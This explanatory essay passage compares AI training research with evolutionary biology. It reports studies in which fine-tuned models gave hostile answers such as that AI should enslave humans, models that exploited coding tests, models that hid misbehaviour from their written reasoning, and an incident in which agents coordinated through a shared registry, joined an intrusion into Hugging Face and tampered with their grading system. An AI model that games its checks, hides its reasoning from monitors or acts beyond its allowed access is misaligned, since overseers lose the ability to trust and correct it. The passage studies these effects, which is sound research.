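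In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't tell the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including some that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

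This resembles a correlated response, since training on one behaviour changed others. When the users in another version asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad effect did not appear. The effect therefore seems to depend less on the code than on what the examples imply about the assistant, perhaps that it is willing to harm its users.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a similar finding from 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Models that had learned to exploit coding tests later behaved badly in unrelated safety tasks.

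Cole and Endler's guppies are probably the best animal comparison for a model that starts giving hostile answers after being trained to write insecure code. The researchers selected fish for chasing a red spot, and male colour and courtship changed too. A correlated response shows only that the traits were linked when selection began. If Fry's argument about imperfect genetic correlations carries over, further training on ordinary questions should be able to remove the hostile answers even if the model goes on writing insecure code.

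### Changing one response without another

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments relevant to modularity on older versions of Anthropic's Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas almost to zero. Training on cases closely resembling the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

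In these results, learning to give advice also changed the model's own conduct, a different task, but practice on cases like those in the test did little to improve its conduct in other situations.

Models are therefore modular in some respects and not in others, and not always as developers would like. Training a model on a few thousand pieces of bad code can change its answers about humanity, yet its good behaviour on a test may not extend to other situations. Modularity probably helped the goodeids, which could stop biting tail bands and still hunt larvae. In an AI model it can be dangerous, because a model that behaves well only in situations resembling a test will look safer than it is.

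In a 2025 study that Brennan and colleagues also describe, Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped showing it in their reasoning. Something similar could happen with sensory traps if lures become harder to tell from prey without becoming more nutritious.

### How long learned conduct lasts

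Brennan and colleagues built a mathematical model of selection among AI agents. Each agent can either complete its task or follow a rule of conduct, and all copies of an agent face the same situation at the same time. Copies that take the rewarded action leave *m* copies each, and the rest leave none. If the environment rewards the task 80 per cent of the time and a share *p* of the copies choose it, the population's long-run growth rate is

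0.8 × log(*mp*) + 0.2 × log(*m*(1 − *p*))

This is highest when *p* is 0.8. A single copy would do better by always choosing the task, since it would succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of 68. But if every copy did that, the population would disappear the first time the environment rewarded conduct. Someone who watched only one copy might think it was failing to pursue its reward, even though selection on the population favoured its behaviour.

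Another version of the agent learns from the rewards it has received. In a simplified example, it starts with one imaginary reward for breaking a rule and one for following it. People then reward it 98 times for following the rule, after which it breaks the rule 1 per cent of the time. If developers move it to a test environment that rewards only finishing the task, ten rewards there for finishing the task by breaking the rule raise this to 10 per cent, and 98 raise it to 50 per cent.

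A complete reversal takes proportionally longer when the agent has more experience with people, but the agent can come to break the rule fairly often while still usually following it. An agent with limited memory is more vulnerable. Moths also seem to keep their sensitive hearing only where bats still hunt them. Without bats, however, moths only stop benefiting from that hearing, whereas the test environment rewards breaking the rule.

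Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that gives the task and the rule fixed weights. Its choices follow the same S-shaped curve as the females' responses in Rowe, Cameron and Day's model. If the rule has a weight of 4, the agent puts the task ahead of the rule half the time when the task's weight is also 4, 88 per cent of the time when it is 6, and more than 99 per cent of the time when it is 10. A task with enough weight can therefore override any rule of finite weight, as a strong enough courtship signal can overcome any fixed threshold. An absolute prohibition would prevent this, but the agent could not adapt if the rule turned out to be mistaken.

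The team's experiments with small neural networks suggest that training targets and memory matter in similar ways, but they do not show that deployed language models work like this. The behaviour of real agents can be hard to interpret. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks in isolated environments. The agents found a software registry they could all reach and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system rather than solving the tasks.

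The investigation does not show that training gave these agents an inner objective of getting good grades. Some agents refused, held back or helped others without benefiting themselves, and Brennan and colleagues point out that the findings do not show how the agents acquired their behaviour. Rodd and colleagues tested whether guppies would peck at orange discs when there was no mate to choose. A comparable test would put the agents where no grade depended on what they did, and see whether they still looked for the grader.
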